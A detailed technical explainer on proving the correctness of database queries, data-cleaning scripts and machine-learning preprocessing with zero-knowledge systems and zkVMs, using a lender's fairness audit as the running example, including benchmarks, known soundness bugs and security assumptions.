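A dash marks a detail that the developers' summaries omit.

| System | Test data | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegriDB | 6 million rows | — | 6,422 s for one query | 184 kB |
| vSQL | 6 million rows | — | 5–120 times less than SNARKs of 2017 | — |
| ZKSQL | 60,000 rows | Two machines, 128 GB each | Minutes | Live exchange, no file |
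| PoneglyphDB | 60,000 rows | Two Xeon processors, 192 GB | 161–313 s | 8.6–29.6 kB |
| TruthTable | 1 million rows | — | 55 s on average | 24 kB on average |
| RogueDB | TPC-H queries | — | 43–8,624 times less than vSQL | — |
| qedb | Millions of rows | — | — | Same for any number of rows |
| Proof of SQL | 200,000 and 10 million rows | Nvidia A100 processors | Under 1 s or 3 s claimed for a million rows | — |

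| System | SQL coverage | Cost of updates | Does the proof hide the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntegriDB | 12 of 22 TPC-H queries | 150 ms | No |
| vSQL | Anything written as a circuit | A proof of the new commitment | No |
| ZKSQL | Six TPC-H queries tested | — | Yes |
| PoneglyphDB | Six TPC-H queries tested | New commitment, 3 s for 60,000 rows | Yes |
| TruthTable | 17 of 22 TPC-H queries | — | Claims correctness only |
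| RogueDB | "Arbitrary" SQL | In proportion to the changes | Claims correctness only |
| qedb | More than earlier accumulator designs | — | Claims correctness only |
| Proof of SQL | Filters, groups, sums, counts | In proportion to the new rows | Yes, according to the developer |

The lender may be unable to use a system that lacks zero knowledge (last column). TruthTable, RogueDB and qedb don't claim it in their abstracts. vSQL+, Zhang and colleagues' successor to vSQL, adds zero knowledge, but Gu and colleagues point out that it can't handle queries the auditor makes up on the spot.

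### Why the speed-ups can't be compared

Pappas and colleagues report speed-ups in the thousands for RogueDB, while Namboothiry and colleagues report that TruthTable is 6.3 to 63 times faster than earlier work. These figures don't show that RogueDB is faster than TruthTable. RogueDB's figure depends on the choice of queries, and its largest gains probably come from queries that need few rows.

The general-purpose proof system underneath can also matter more than the new idea in a paper. *VerfGraph* offers an unusually clear example, because its designers tested their methods on two such systems. They compared VerfGraph with an earlier system, ZKGraph, on a query about people's connections in a social network with 240,000 links:

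| Methods | Proof system | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKGraph | Halo2 | 330 s | 58 KiB |
| VerfGraph | Halo2 | 182 s | 32 KiB |
| VerfGraph | Plonky3 | 6.7 s | 759 KiB |

The total speed-up for this query is 49 times. The new methods alone made the proof 1.8 times faster, and changing the proof system made it another 27 times faster but also much larger. PoneglyphDB also runs on Halo2, so a newer system could be much faster without a better way to prove joins.

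Gu and colleagues rebuilt vSQL's query logic on a later proof system called Libra instead of running vSQL itself. This rebuilt version took 3 to 6 times as long as PoneglyphDB. That result therefore can't be compared directly with the speed-ups over vSQL that Pappas and colleagues report.

Developers also start timing at different points. PoneglyphDB's times exclude generating the public parameters, which took between 104 and 832 seconds, though one set serves many queries. They include more than 50 seconds of fixed work per proof, which is a large share of the total for a small table. Secrecy also affects speed, because a system that hides nothing can skip the dummy rows that slowed some ZKSQL queries. An auditor's best test is to have the company time the actual query on a table of the right size, with the secrecy that the audit requires.

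### Linked records and similar items

An auditor might want to query connections instead of rows, for instance to count the buyers on a shopping site who have links to a suspicious seller. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) presented ZKGraph for such queries in *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition*. ZKGraph breaks each query into steps from a record to its neighbors.

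To prove the shortest path between two accounts, the prover supplies every account's distance from the starting point. The circuit checks that each distance is one more than some neighbor's, so a path of that length exists. It also checks that no link joins two accounts whose distances differ by more than one, so no shorter path exists. VerfGraph extends this to links with different weights and adds a way to count results.

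Other audits look for similar items, for example to check for copyright reasons whether any training image resembles a given work. Software can turn each image or text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have nearby vectors. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a search over a committed snapshot of such vectors was run correctly. To save work, V3DB divides the vectors into groups, searches only the groups closest to the query, and estimates distances from compressed copies of the vectors.

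A proof took 0.8 seconds with room for 8,192 vectors. With room for 65,536 and more demanding settings, it took 24 seconds and used 447 GiB of memory on a 256-core server. The operator has to rebuild the index and publish a new commitment after an update. Building an index for a million vectors took between 39 seconds and 76 minutes.

The proof shows that V3DB followed its published search procedure, but that procedure is approximate. With the settings that took the least computation to prove, the true nearest vector was among the top 100 results for 87% of queries on one benchmark and 42% on another. Ordinary software with the same settings did about as well, so the misses come from the search method rather than the proof. A rightsholder could therefore receive a valid proof of a search that missed a close imitation.

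### What audit queries still lack

TPC-H queries concern orders, parts and suppliers, so a system that proves 17 of the 22 may still be unable to prove the queries an auditor needs. A claim to support "arbitrary SQL" doesn't guarantee that it can, either. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase to mean that somebody could write the query as a circuit, and Gu and colleagues use it in their title although they tested six queries and simplified some of them.

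The most obvious gap is text search, which an auditor might need to find every application in which a loan officer's notes mention maternity leave. PoneglyphDB's tests, like ZKSQL's, left the text search out of query Q9. Gu and colleagues say they have built circuits for matching and joining text, but they don't report how long these take. Proof of SQL can store text and test whether two values are equal, but its developer doesn't list pattern search among its features. VerfGraph's tests used simplified codes for text and dates.

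The systems that describe their number formats also lack exact floating-point arithmetic. ZKSQL and PoneglyphDB turn decimals into 64-bit integers, V3DB scales and rounds its vectors, and Proof of SQL has a decimal type. This is usually fine for money, since a bank can count in cents. It is harder to prove a query that must match a company's floating-point risk scores exactly.

Auditors can work around some missing operations. Proof of SQL's listed operations don't include division, but an auditor can get an average by asking for a sum and a count and dividing them afterwards. To find loans of more than four times an applicant's income, the query can compare the loan with 4 · income instead of dividing the loan by the income. PoneglyphDB supports averages, medians and standard deviations.

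No such trick works for user-defined functions, which are ordinary code that a company adds to its database. A lender might use one to clean up employers' names or to calculate the completeness score it uses to choose which applications to keep. None of the developers advertises support for these functions. Someone would have to rewrite each one as a circuit and show that it behaves like the original, or run the SQL engine and the function together inside a zkVM.

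## How can ordinary preprocessing code be proved?

If no query circuit supports a cleaning script, the lender can run the script in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) to prove that it was executed correctly. A zkVM is a simple processor written as equations. Its developers build the circuit for that processor once, and the lender can then prove the execution of any program that runs on it, including text searches and user-defined functions.

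Developers built most zkVMs for blockchains such as Ethereum, where one proof can save thousands of computers from repeating the same transactions. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) puts the value that depends on SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, at more than $5.5 billion. With that much money at stake, zkVMs have quickly become faster, and researchers have searched hard for their bugs.

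### From a script to equations

Most zkVMs imitate a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open standard that defines a few dozen simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, loading a value from memory or jumping to another part of the program. A compiler turns code in a language such as Rust into these instructions.

Suppose the file stores missing incomes as 0, and the lender's script replaces each one with the average income of 52,000. The processor has small storage slots called registers, named x0 to x31. It might take four steps to process an applicant with no recorded income.

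| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the income from memory address 40 into x5 | x5 = 0 |
| 2 | Go to the next applicant if x5 is not 0 | No jump |
| 3 | Copy the average from x6 into x5 | x5 = 52,000 |
| 4 | Store x5 at address 40 | Address 40 holds 52,000 |

The zkVM runs the program and records every step in a table called the execution trace, which becomes part of the witness. The circuit then checks each row against the definition of its instruction. RISC-V registers hold 32 bits, and an addition drops anything beyond that, so for c as the sum of a and b the circuit requires

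a + b = c + k · 2^32,

where k is 0 or 1 and range checks keep c within 32 bits. Further equations check that each row uses the instruction that the program has at that point and that the next row continues in the right place. The lender therefore can't skip step 3 or jump when x5 is 0.

For an applicant with a recorded income, the program runs only the first two steps. A query circuit typically computes both branches for every row, but a trace contains only the branch that the program took.

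Memory needs its own check, because a program may load a value that it stored millions of steps earlier. A common method lists every access to memory and sorts the list by address and then by step:

| Address | Step | Access | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | Load | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | Store | 52,000 |
| 40 | 90 | Load | 52,000 |
| 44 | 5 | Load | 30,000 |

The product test from the query proofs confirms that the sorted list has the same accesses as the trace. Each load must then have the same value as the row above it if both rows have the same address. If the lender claimed that step 90 still loaded a 0, the claim would conflict with the 52,000 in the row above. The first load from each address must match the memory's initial contents.

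### Splitting a long run

A run of several billion steps is too long for one trace, so the zkVM splits it into segments. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* describes how memory carries over from one segment to the next. Memory is divided into 1 kB pages, which form the leaves of a Merkle tree. When a segment ends, the lender's computer stores the pages, and the Merkle root commits to them. The next segment starts from that root, and the zkVM checks each page against the root when the program first uses it.

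This check takes 1,130 cycles on average. A cycle is the unit of work in a zkVM, and most RISC-V instructions take one or two. Saving a changed page at the end of a segment takes about another 1,130 cycles, so a script that reads a large table out of order takes more cycles than one that reads it in order.

The prover can prove the segments in parallel and then combine their proofs by recursion. Each combining step also checks that one segment ended in the state in which the next began. Starknet's *Benchmarks Report* (2025) tested several zkVMs on a 24-core server. RISC Zero's final proof was 223 kB whether the program hashed 256 bytes or half a megabyte, and checking it took 10 to 24 milliseconds.

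### Linking the cleaned table to the raw one

A verifier has to know which program ran. RISC Zero identifies a program by its image ID, the Merkle root of the memory at the start of the run, which includes the program's instructions. Changing one instruction changes the ID. A proof also comes with a public output, to which the program writes whatever the verifier may see. The lender's script could look like this:

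```
read the raw table and two salts                  (private)
C0 = SHA-256(raw table, first salt)
replace each missing income with the average
C1 = SHA-256(cleaned table, second salt)
write C0, C1 and both row counts to the public output
```

The verifier checks the proof against the image ID, compares C0 with the commitment the lender registered, and compares C1 with the input of the scoring proof. So the lender can't drop rows before or after the first hash.

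The ID refers to compiled instructions, but an auditor wants to read the source code. To confirm that the two match, someone on the auditor's side has to compile the published source with the same compiler and settings and get the same ID. The settings may be unusual, because tuning them can speed up proving. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) reports that settings found by automated search made proving up to 2.2 times faster than a standard high level of optimization.

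If the script reads today's date or generates a random number, the value comes from the lender's own computer. The auditor should fix values such as cutoffs and random seeds in advance and have the program publish them.

### How long does a gigabyte take?

SHA-256 works on 64 bytes at a time, so the script has to hash about 15.6 million blocks to compute C0 for a 1 GB raw file. A zkVM can do this with ordinary instructions or with an accelerator, a separate circuit for one common operation. RISC Zero's *Precompiles* lists accelerators for SHA-256, modular multiplication and two kinds of cryptography used in signatures.

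In Starknet's test from July 2025, SP1 needed about 4,710 cycles per block without its accelerator and 1,083 with it. The script also has to parse the file by splitting the text into fields and turning digits into numbers. The estimate below assumes that parsing a simple format takes 20 cycles per byte.

| Task | Cycles | Total for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing with ordinary instructions | 4,710 per block | 73.6 billion |
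| Hashing with an accelerator | 1,083 per block | 16.9 billion |
| Parsing | 20 per byte (assumed) | 20 billion |

Hashing and parsing together take 93.6 billion cycles without the accelerator and 36.9 billion with it. BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) gives proving speeds for three zkVMs on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor for data centers. Succinct says its newer version of SP1, called Hypercube, is four times as fast as SP1 Turbo on programs that mostly compute. If the cycle counts were the same for every system, the times on one H100 would be:

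| zkVM | Cycles per second | Without accelerator | With accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | 1.1 million | 23.6 hours | 9.3 hours |
| SP1 Turbo | 3.45 million | 7.5 hours | 3 hours |
| SP1 Hypercube | 13.8 million, if the claim holds | 1.9 hours | 45 minutes |
| Airbender | 21.8 million | 72 minutes | 28 minutes |

These times are probably too short. ZKsync, which develops Airbender, ran the speed comparison itself, on a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers and hardly uses memory. An accelerated cycle also takes more work to prove than an ordinary one. In Starknet's test, SP1's accelerator cut the number of cycles by a factor of 4.3 but the time by a factor of only 2.2. If the cleaned table is as large as the raw file, computing C1 also adds 16.9 or 73.6 billion cycles.

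Graphics processors make proving much faster. In Starknet's test, which used none, SP1 took 514 seconds to prove the hash of half a megabyte, or 234 seconds with the accelerator. At that rate, proving the hash of a gigabyte would take 11 days, or 5 with the accelerator. In 2026, a contributor to the Bitcoin Development Mailing List used RISC Zero to prove that a hash-based signature was valid. That took 4.1 seconds on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, and more than 14 minutes on a small AMD processor.

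The code around an accelerator can take far more cycles than the accelerator itself. According to RISC Zero, its SHA-256 accelerator takes 68 cycles per block. In Starknet's test, however, RISC Zero with the accelerator used 5,959 cycles per block to hash a long input, compared with 769 per block to hash a 32-byte value repeatedly. The difference is 81 cycles per byte of input. It is the same without the accelerator, so the program probably spent those cycles reading its input. According to RISC Zero's guide, the standard way to read input unpacks it into data structures, and the guide recommends a more direct way for raw bytes. Reading a gigabyte at this rate would take 81 billion cycles, more than SP1 needs to hash it without an accelerator.

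In the same test, another zkVM, Jolt, which relies heavily on lookups, proved the hash of 2,048 bytes in 3.3 seconds, compared with 15 for SP1 and 29 for RISC Zero, but it failed on anything longer. Jolt has since gained a SHA-256 accelerator that cuts cycles by a factor of 10 to 100, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Starknet's own S-two was the fastest on half a megabyte, at 43 seconds. It runs programs in Cairo, a language designed for proofs, so the lender would have to rewrite its script.

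The proving time is manageable for a small audit. If each of the lender's 1,000 applications is 2 kB, hashing and parsing them with an accelerator takes about 74 million cycles. At SP1 Turbo's speed, proving those cycles takes about 21 seconds, plus some fixed time for each proof.

### A database engine inside a zkVM

The lender could compile an entire SQL engine, load the applications as private input, and publish the answer next to C0. A search of loan officers' notes for "maternity leave" and the company's own functions would then both be ordinary code.

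RISC Zero can also prove exact floating-point arithmetic, which the purpose-built query systems either lack or replace with integer arithmetic. It has no floating-point instructions, so it emulates each operation with 60 to 140 cycles of integer instructions. Rescaling ten columns of a million rows takes one subtraction and one division per value, or about 2 billion cycles in total, and proving it takes about half an hour on the H100. With integers, the same job would take about half a minute.

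A circuit for a particular join may lack the condition that would reveal a lost match, but a zkVM proves that the engine's own join code ran, instruction by instruction. The auditor then relies on the engine's code and the equations for the processor. Many other programs use the same equations, so more people test them than would test a circuit for one type of join.

The purpose-built systems are probably still much faster. TruthTable took 55 seconds on average to prove a query on a million rows. If each row takes up 100 bytes, a zkVM running at SP1 Turbo's speed would need about 8 minutes to hash the table with an accelerator before starting the query. The comparison is rough because the hardware may differ. Published zkVM tests mostly measure hashes, signatures, Fibonacci numbers and Ethereum blocks. They are a poor guide to the speed of a SQL engine or a dataframe library (software that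 handles tables in memory), so the lender would have to time its own query.

*A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) compares zkVMs and proof systems with custom circuits on the same tasks. No type of system was best at everything. With eight processor cores, two systems with custom circuits had the lowest overall proving times and memory use. The zkVMs were easier to program but needed more memory and produced larger proofs.

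An engine designed for a fast server may be a poor choice for a zkVM. RISC Zero's processor has a single core, so dividing work among threads only slows it down, and fetching data ahead of time doesn't help. ZKSQL's approach does help, because the lender's computer can sort the table outside the zkVM and the proven program only has to check the result. If the query concerns only part of the table, the program can load that part and check it against a Merkle root instead of hashing the whole table, although this doesn't show that it loaded every relevant row.

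Many companies clean their data in Python, but RISC Zero and SP1 mainly support Rust. The lender could compile a Python interpreter for the zkVM, but each line of Python would then take many machine instructions, and the libraries the script uses would also have to run in the zkVM. Rewriting the script in Rust is usually more practical. The auditor should then compare the two versions on test data, because the proof covers only the Rust version.

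### A short proof may still reveal data

A zkVM's proof, like other proofs sold as "ZK", may be short without hiding its inputs, since many of the records that blockchain companies process are already public. Hulek and colleagues treat the systems they tested as producing short proofs of correctness, with privacy depending on the system and how it is used. L2BEAT, which reviews blockchain systems, notes that programs in a zkVM can have private inputs. "Private" here means only that the verifier doesn't receive the inputs.

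The lender should ask the developer for a zero-knowledge guarantee that specifies the version and type of proof the lender will use. It also has to choose the prover carefully, because a prover needs the whole witness. Using Succinct's network of outside provers would therefore disclose every application.

### When the circuit leaves out an equation

The most direct way to forge a zkVM proof is to find an instruction that the circuit doesn't fully check. Wen and colleagues describe such a bug in the zkVM OpenVM. It affected the instruction that adds a constant to a register, which programs use constantly, for example to count down by one.

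The constant has 12 bits, and −1 is stored as 4,095. The circuit splits it into a lower and an upper part and checks that

lower + 256 · upper = constant.

An honest prover splits 4,095 into 255 and 15, since 255 + 256 · 15 = 4,095. The upper part has only 4 bits and should never exceed 15, but OpenVM's circuit allowed any byte. A cheating prover could enter 31 instead, and the circuit would then use 255 + 256 · 31 = 8,191 in place of 4,095. Normal tests don't reveal the error because an honest prover always enters 15 and gets the right result.

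Wen and colleagues built a tool called BEAK to look for such gaps. It runs programs that reach unusual cases, such as division by zero, then alters the trace at that step and checks whether the verifier still accepts the proof. The researchers collected 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, 28 of which could let a cheating prover prove something false. BEAK found 25 of the 37, while an earlier tool found 5. BEAK also found 14 new bugs in four of the systems, and the developers have fixed them all.

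Three of these bugs, found in unrelated zkVMs, made it possible to change register x0, which must always contain 0. A compiled script usually checks whether a value is 0 by comparing it with x0, so a nonzero x0 could change which incomes the lender's script treats as missing. In another bug, a circuit's time stamps wrapped around at about 2^31, so the circuit could not reliably determine which of two memory accesses came first.

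Security reviews can miss bugs. *Arguzz* (2025) reports 11 bugs in RISC Zero, Jolt and Nexus, including three that allowed false proofs. RISC Zero was already in use and had passed audits when its developers paid a $50,000 bounty for one of the bugs.

Segments and recursion add more places for errors. In April 2026 Succinct disclosed a Hypercube bug that OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) rates 8.9 out of 10 in severity. The circuit that combines segment proofs didn't properly tie each proof to the number of rows, so it could accept a segment proof that the ordinary verifier would reject. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026), the bug affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 but not version 5. A lender that used an affected version should prove its results again, because a verifier can't detect a forgery by examining the proof.

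Bugs can also prevent an honest prover from producing a proof. Researchers at the security firm zkSecurity found seven cases in SP1, OpenVM and a third zkVM, Pico, in which the system either computed a wrong result or could not prove a correct one. A company being audited could plausibly blame such a bug for its failure to deliver a proof that would embarrass it.

### Verified circuits and second opinions

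Formal verification can rule out missing equations for the parts it covers. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* reports that the company and its partners have mathematically verified the circuits for all 62 RISC-V instructions in Hypercube against the official specification. According to Reservoir, an index of packages for the proof checker Lean, the verification covers the same equations that the production code uses. The proofs that no false row can pass are finished, but five proofs that the circuit accepts every valid row are still incomplete.

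The April bug was in the recursion circuit, outside this verified core. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) explain in *zkEVM Security Sprint* that a system can be unsound even when its segments, memory and recursion are each sound, because developers often leave the assumptions that connect them unstated. The three, who work for the Ethereum Foundation, asked zkVM teams for a written argument that the complete system is secure, due on December 1, 2026. *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* also plans to verify the program that runs inside the zkVM, and a regulator could ask for the same verification of a data-cleaning script if every bank used one standard script.

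The lender can also prove the same script with two unrelated zkVMs. The auditor checks both proofs and confirms that they publish the same C0 and C1. To forge the result, the lender would need a flaw in each system that leads to the same false output. The x0 bugs show that independent teams can make the same mistake, so a second proof reduces the risk less than it would if the two systems' flaws were unrelated. It also roughly doubles the proving work, which is manageable for 1,000 applications but may not be for a gigabyte of data.

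### Predictable challenges and disproved conjectures

Even when a circuit has no missing equations, its proofs can be trusted only if the proof system is secure. The Fiat–Shamir method assumes that the prover can't exploit the hash function that generates the challenges. In January 2025, the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption fails for one well-known type of proof, whatever hash function it uses. They attacked GKR, a method that works through a circuit layer by layer and that vSQL builds on.

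The attack proves a computation that includes the hash function used to generate the proof's challenge. The circuit can then calculate its own challenge, and the attacker designs it so that a false claim passes the check for that challenge. For any honest circuit, an attacker could build another that gives the same answers but lets the attacker prove a false one.

The attacker has to choose the circuit, but a zkVM's circuit is fixed and only the program changes. This makes the attack harder to transfer to a zkVM but doesn't rule it out. The remaining risk is a good reason to have the auditor choose or at least review the program. A reviewer can look for code that recalculates the proof system's challenges, which a cleaning script has no need to do.

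Hash-based proofs, which most zkVMs use, have a different problem. The prover expands its data into a longer list, commits to it, and opens a few random positions. If the claim is false, a large share of the positions contain errors, so each opening has a good chance of revealing one. Developers need to know how large that share is guaranteed to be.

For a list twice as long as the original data, mathematicians have long had a proof that covers error shares up to about 29%, and many developers relied on a conjecture that extended this range to nearly 50%.

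| Share of errors | Chance that one opening misses them | Openings needed for a risk of one in 2^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (conjectured) | 50% | 100 |
| 29% (proved) | 71% | 200 |

The conjecture thus halved the number of openings and made proofs much shorter. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, developers who work between the two limits gain speed but give up the mathematical guarantee.

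In late 2025, researchers disproved several versions of the conjecture. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, making a forgery about a million times easier. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simple counterexample just below the upper limit.

Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) report in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* that one group has since proved a closely related property up to the limit for a large class of fields, and that Jeronimo has extended the proof to the question that matters here. This doesn't contradict the counterexample, which lies very close to the limit, at a distance that shrinks as the data grow. These results may eventually let developers use fewer openings again with a proper guarantee, if the exact numbers are favorable.

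Meanwhile, developers can aim for more security and rely only on proved results. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a long-term target of 128 bits of security and at first accepted 100. Kadianakis later asked teams to reach 100 bits without unproved conjectures by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. Khovratovich and colleagues moved the 128-bit deadline to early December. In Starknet's 2025 report, SP1 and OpenVM had 100 bits and RISC Zero had 96. Succinct says Hypercube no longer depends on these conjectures.

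An audit probably needs less security than a blockchain, where one forged proof could let someone steal billions. But a proof that a court must be able to trust in ten years should still have a security margin, because proofs rated at 100 bits of security in 2025 turned out to be less secure within months.

### Do the weaknesses announced in December 2026 matter here?

Nobody outside a small group knows whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect zkVMs. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies' statement does not specify whether elliptic curves are affected. Of two US government notices issued on December 2, one reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the other described a significant threat.

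Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. One of those standards is SLH-DSA, the signature scheme in the Bitcoin contributor's test, which can be built from the hash function SHA-256 alone. A serious general weakness in SHA-256 would almost certainly have damaged SLH-DSA, so commitments like C0 and C1 are probably safe.

The clue doesn't extend to elliptic curves, or to Poseidon and similar hash functions, which many zkVMs use inside their proofs. A company that wants a very short proof can wrap a hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof, which is smaller than a kilobyte but relies on elliptic curves. The lender should keep the original proof and give it to the auditor, because it stays valid even if the curve turns out to be weak, and a few hundred kilobytes is easy to store and send.

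The companies' earlier public findings are less of a concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, but the zkVM proofs described here rely on neither.

### A valid proof of a wrong rule

Suppose one of the lender's branches exports incomes with a point as the thousands separator, so that 48,000 appears as "48.000". The script reads this as 48. Because the income isn't 0, the script doesn't replace it with the average. The model then declines the loan because the income is so low.

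Every proof in the chain verifies, because the program did exactly what its code specifies. If most of that branch's customers belong to group B, the measured gap in approval rates may grow, and the audit would correctly report a gap caused partly by a parsing error. A different mistake, such as deleting the records with odd values, could shrink the gap instead. Neither a formally verified zkVM nor a second prover would help in either case, since both would reproduce the error.

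The auditor can look for such mistakes without seeing private data. The program is public, so the auditor can run it on invented applications with unusual formats, duplicate entries and missing fields, and compare the results with the rule the lender declared. This needs no cryptography and takes seconds on a laptop.

Along with C0 and C1, the program can publish a few counts for each group, such as how many incomes it filled in and how many were below 1,000. If 3 people in group A and 90 in group B appear to earn less than 1,000 a year, the auditor knows to ask about group B's incomes. The program has to include these counts before the lender registers it, because a later change would produce a new image ID and require new proofs.

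## Which machine-learning preprocessing steps can be proved?

Even a correct query result has to be processed before a model can use it. The lender's software has to fill the gaps in each application, turn words into numbers and put incomes and ages on similar scales. An AI company usually discards much of its raw data, then has to decode images or split text into tokens. A zkVM can prove all of these steps if the company can run enough cycles, but several have specialized proofs that take less computation.

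### Missing values and categories

*BGA* (2026), a detector for malicious network traffic, handles missing values in the simplest way, by deleting every record with a missing or infinite value. That may be reasonable for network logs, but the same rule removed 125 declined group B applicants from the lender's data. A lender that deletes incomplete rows should therefore also publish how many it removed from each group.

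Filling a gap is easy to prove. For each row, the lender supplies a bit m, which is 1 if the income is missing. The equality test from the query proofs stops it from choosing m freely, and the circuit requires

filled = x + m · (μ − x),

where x is the stored income and μ is the average. If m is 0, the income stays the same, and if m is 1, it becomes μ.

Categories need a different step, because a model can't do arithmetic with "self-employed". Label encoding numbers the categories, for example 1 for employed, 2 for self-employed and 3 for retired, but the model may then treat "retired" as three times "employed". To avoid this, *BGA* uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the right one. Code 2 becomes 0, 1, 0. The circuit checks that each column holds 0 or 1 and that

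b1 + b2 + b3 = 1 and b1 + 2 · b2 + 3 · b3 = code.

Three categories therefore need five equations and no range checks, which is less work than the comparison a date filter needs for every row. The program must also specify how to handle a category that never appeared in the training data. Otherwise, the lender could decide case by case.

### Scaling with whole numbers

The usual way to rescale incomes is z-score normalization, which subtracts the average μ from each income and divides the result by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the incomes spread. An income with a z-score of 1.4 is 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

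Suppose the training records contain the incomes 30,000, 48,000, 52,000 and 70,000. The lender's software calculates the results, and the circuit checks them with whole numbers:

| Quantity | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50,000 | 4 · 50,000 = 200,000, the sum of the incomes |
| Variance | 202,000,000 | 4 · 202,000,000 = 808,000,000, the sum of the squared distances from the average |
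| Standard deviation | 14,212 | 14,212² ≤ 202,000,000 < 14,213² |
| z-score of 70,000, in steps of 1/256 | 360 | 20,000 · 256 = 360 · 14,212 + 3,680 |

The circuit uses two squares to confirm a square root, so it never has to compute the root itself. If the average or the variance didn't divide evenly, those rows would have remainders too.

The computed z-score is 360/256, or 1.40625, while the exact value is about 1.40720. Almost all of this error comes from the last division, which can lose up to 1/256, or about 0.0039. Rounding σ down changes the result by less than 0.0001. With 32 binary digits after the point, the error from the division would fall below one billionth, but the lender would also have to store σ with more digits.

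The direction of rounding also affects the result. An income of 30,000 is as far below the average as 70,000 is above it, but rounding down gives −361 instead of −360. Rounding to the nearest step avoids this asymmetry and halves the largest possible error. The public program has to specify which of the two methods it uses.

Decision trees depend on the order of values more than on their scale, so they can use bins instead. *ZKBoost* divides the range between a feature's smallest and largest values into bins of equal width. Four bins for the incomes above would start at 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, so 48,000 would fall into the second. A circuit can confirm this by comparing the income with the edges on either side. The proof would still verify if one mistyped income of 2 million pushed all four real incomes into the first bin.

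### Where the average has to come from

If the circuit accepted μ as a private number without checking it, the lender could use a different μ for each batch of applicants. An applicant who earns 45,000 has a z-score of −0.35 when μ is 50,000 and +0.35 when μ is 40,000. The lender should prove μ and σ once, commit to them, and use that commitment whenever it scales data for training, testing or real decisions.

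Both μ and σ should be computed from the training records alone. Test records stand in for applicants the model has never seen, and an average that includes them leaks information about the test into the training. *BGA* follows a "split-then-fit" rule, in which the software first sets aside 20% of the records for testing, then derives every statistic and chooses the features from the other 80%. With thousands of records, the leak through an average is usually tiny. Leakage can be serious if the software uses all the records to pick the features that best predict the outcome, because the test results then overstate the model's performance. The proof of μ and σ must therefore start from a commitment to the training split, since a commitment to the whole table would allow the leak.

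*ZKBoost* includes a check of this type. Its trees start from a single prediction for everybody, which depends on the share p of positive labels. The verifier's procedure recomputes this starting value from the labels and rejects any other. The exact formula is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is awkward in a circuit, so the procedure uses

2 · (u + u³/3 + u⁵/5), where u = 2p − 1.

For an approval rate of 57%, the exact value and the approximation agree to three decimal places. For fraud data with 1% positive labels, the exact value is −4.60 and the approximation gives −2.95, unless the procedure's limits on p change p first. Later trees can correct a poor starting value, but the model may differ from one that ordinary software would have trained.

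### Choosing the test records at random

A lender that controls the random split can search for one that makes the gap in approval rates between two groups look small. Suppose it holds back 200 of the 1,000 applications for testing, about 100 from each group. The true gap is 20 points, but the gap in a random test set typically differs from this by about 6 points. If the lender tries 100 splits in private and keeps the one with the smallest gap, it can expect a gap of only about 4 points. The chosen test set would not look unusual, because every split was random.

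Public randomness prevents this search:

1. The lender commits to the 1,000 applications in a fixed order.
2. A public source then releases a random number, the seed, which nobody could have predicted.
3. For each row number i, anyone can compute the hash H(seed, i). The 200 rows with the lowest hashes become the test set.
4. The lender proves that it trained on the other 800 rows and tested on these 200.

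The split needs no proof because the seed and the row numbers are public, so the verifier can repeat the third step. The order of the first two steps is essential because a lender that already knew the seed could arrange its table to keep declined applicants from group B out of the test. A lender could also claim a technical fault after an unfavorable seed and commit again, which is another reason to register only one commitment per period.

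If someone applied twice, one application may end up in the training data and the other in the test data, so the model is tested on a person it was trained on. Hashing the applicant's number instead of the row number puts both applications in the same set. But applicant numbers are private, so the lender would have to prove that it computed those hashes correctly.

### Wavelets and principal components

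Sensor data often need more preparation. *ezDPS* (Wang and Hoang, 2023) provides proofs for a pipeline that removes noise from a record, reduces the record to fewer numbers and classifies it.

The first stage uses wavelets to reduce noise. A simple wavelet replaces each pair of values with their average and half their difference, so 10 and 12 become 11 and −1, and 30 and 20 become 25 and 5. Small differences are probably noise, so each half-difference is moved toward zero by up to a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, −1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 3. Reversing the first step then gives 11, 11, 28 and 22. The wavelet in ezDPS works the same way but combines four values at a time.

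The second stage, principal component analysis, replaces many related measurements with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. Suppose a record is (2, −1) after subtracting the average, and the two lists of weights are (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The weighted sums are 2 and −11, and checking them directly takes four multiplications.

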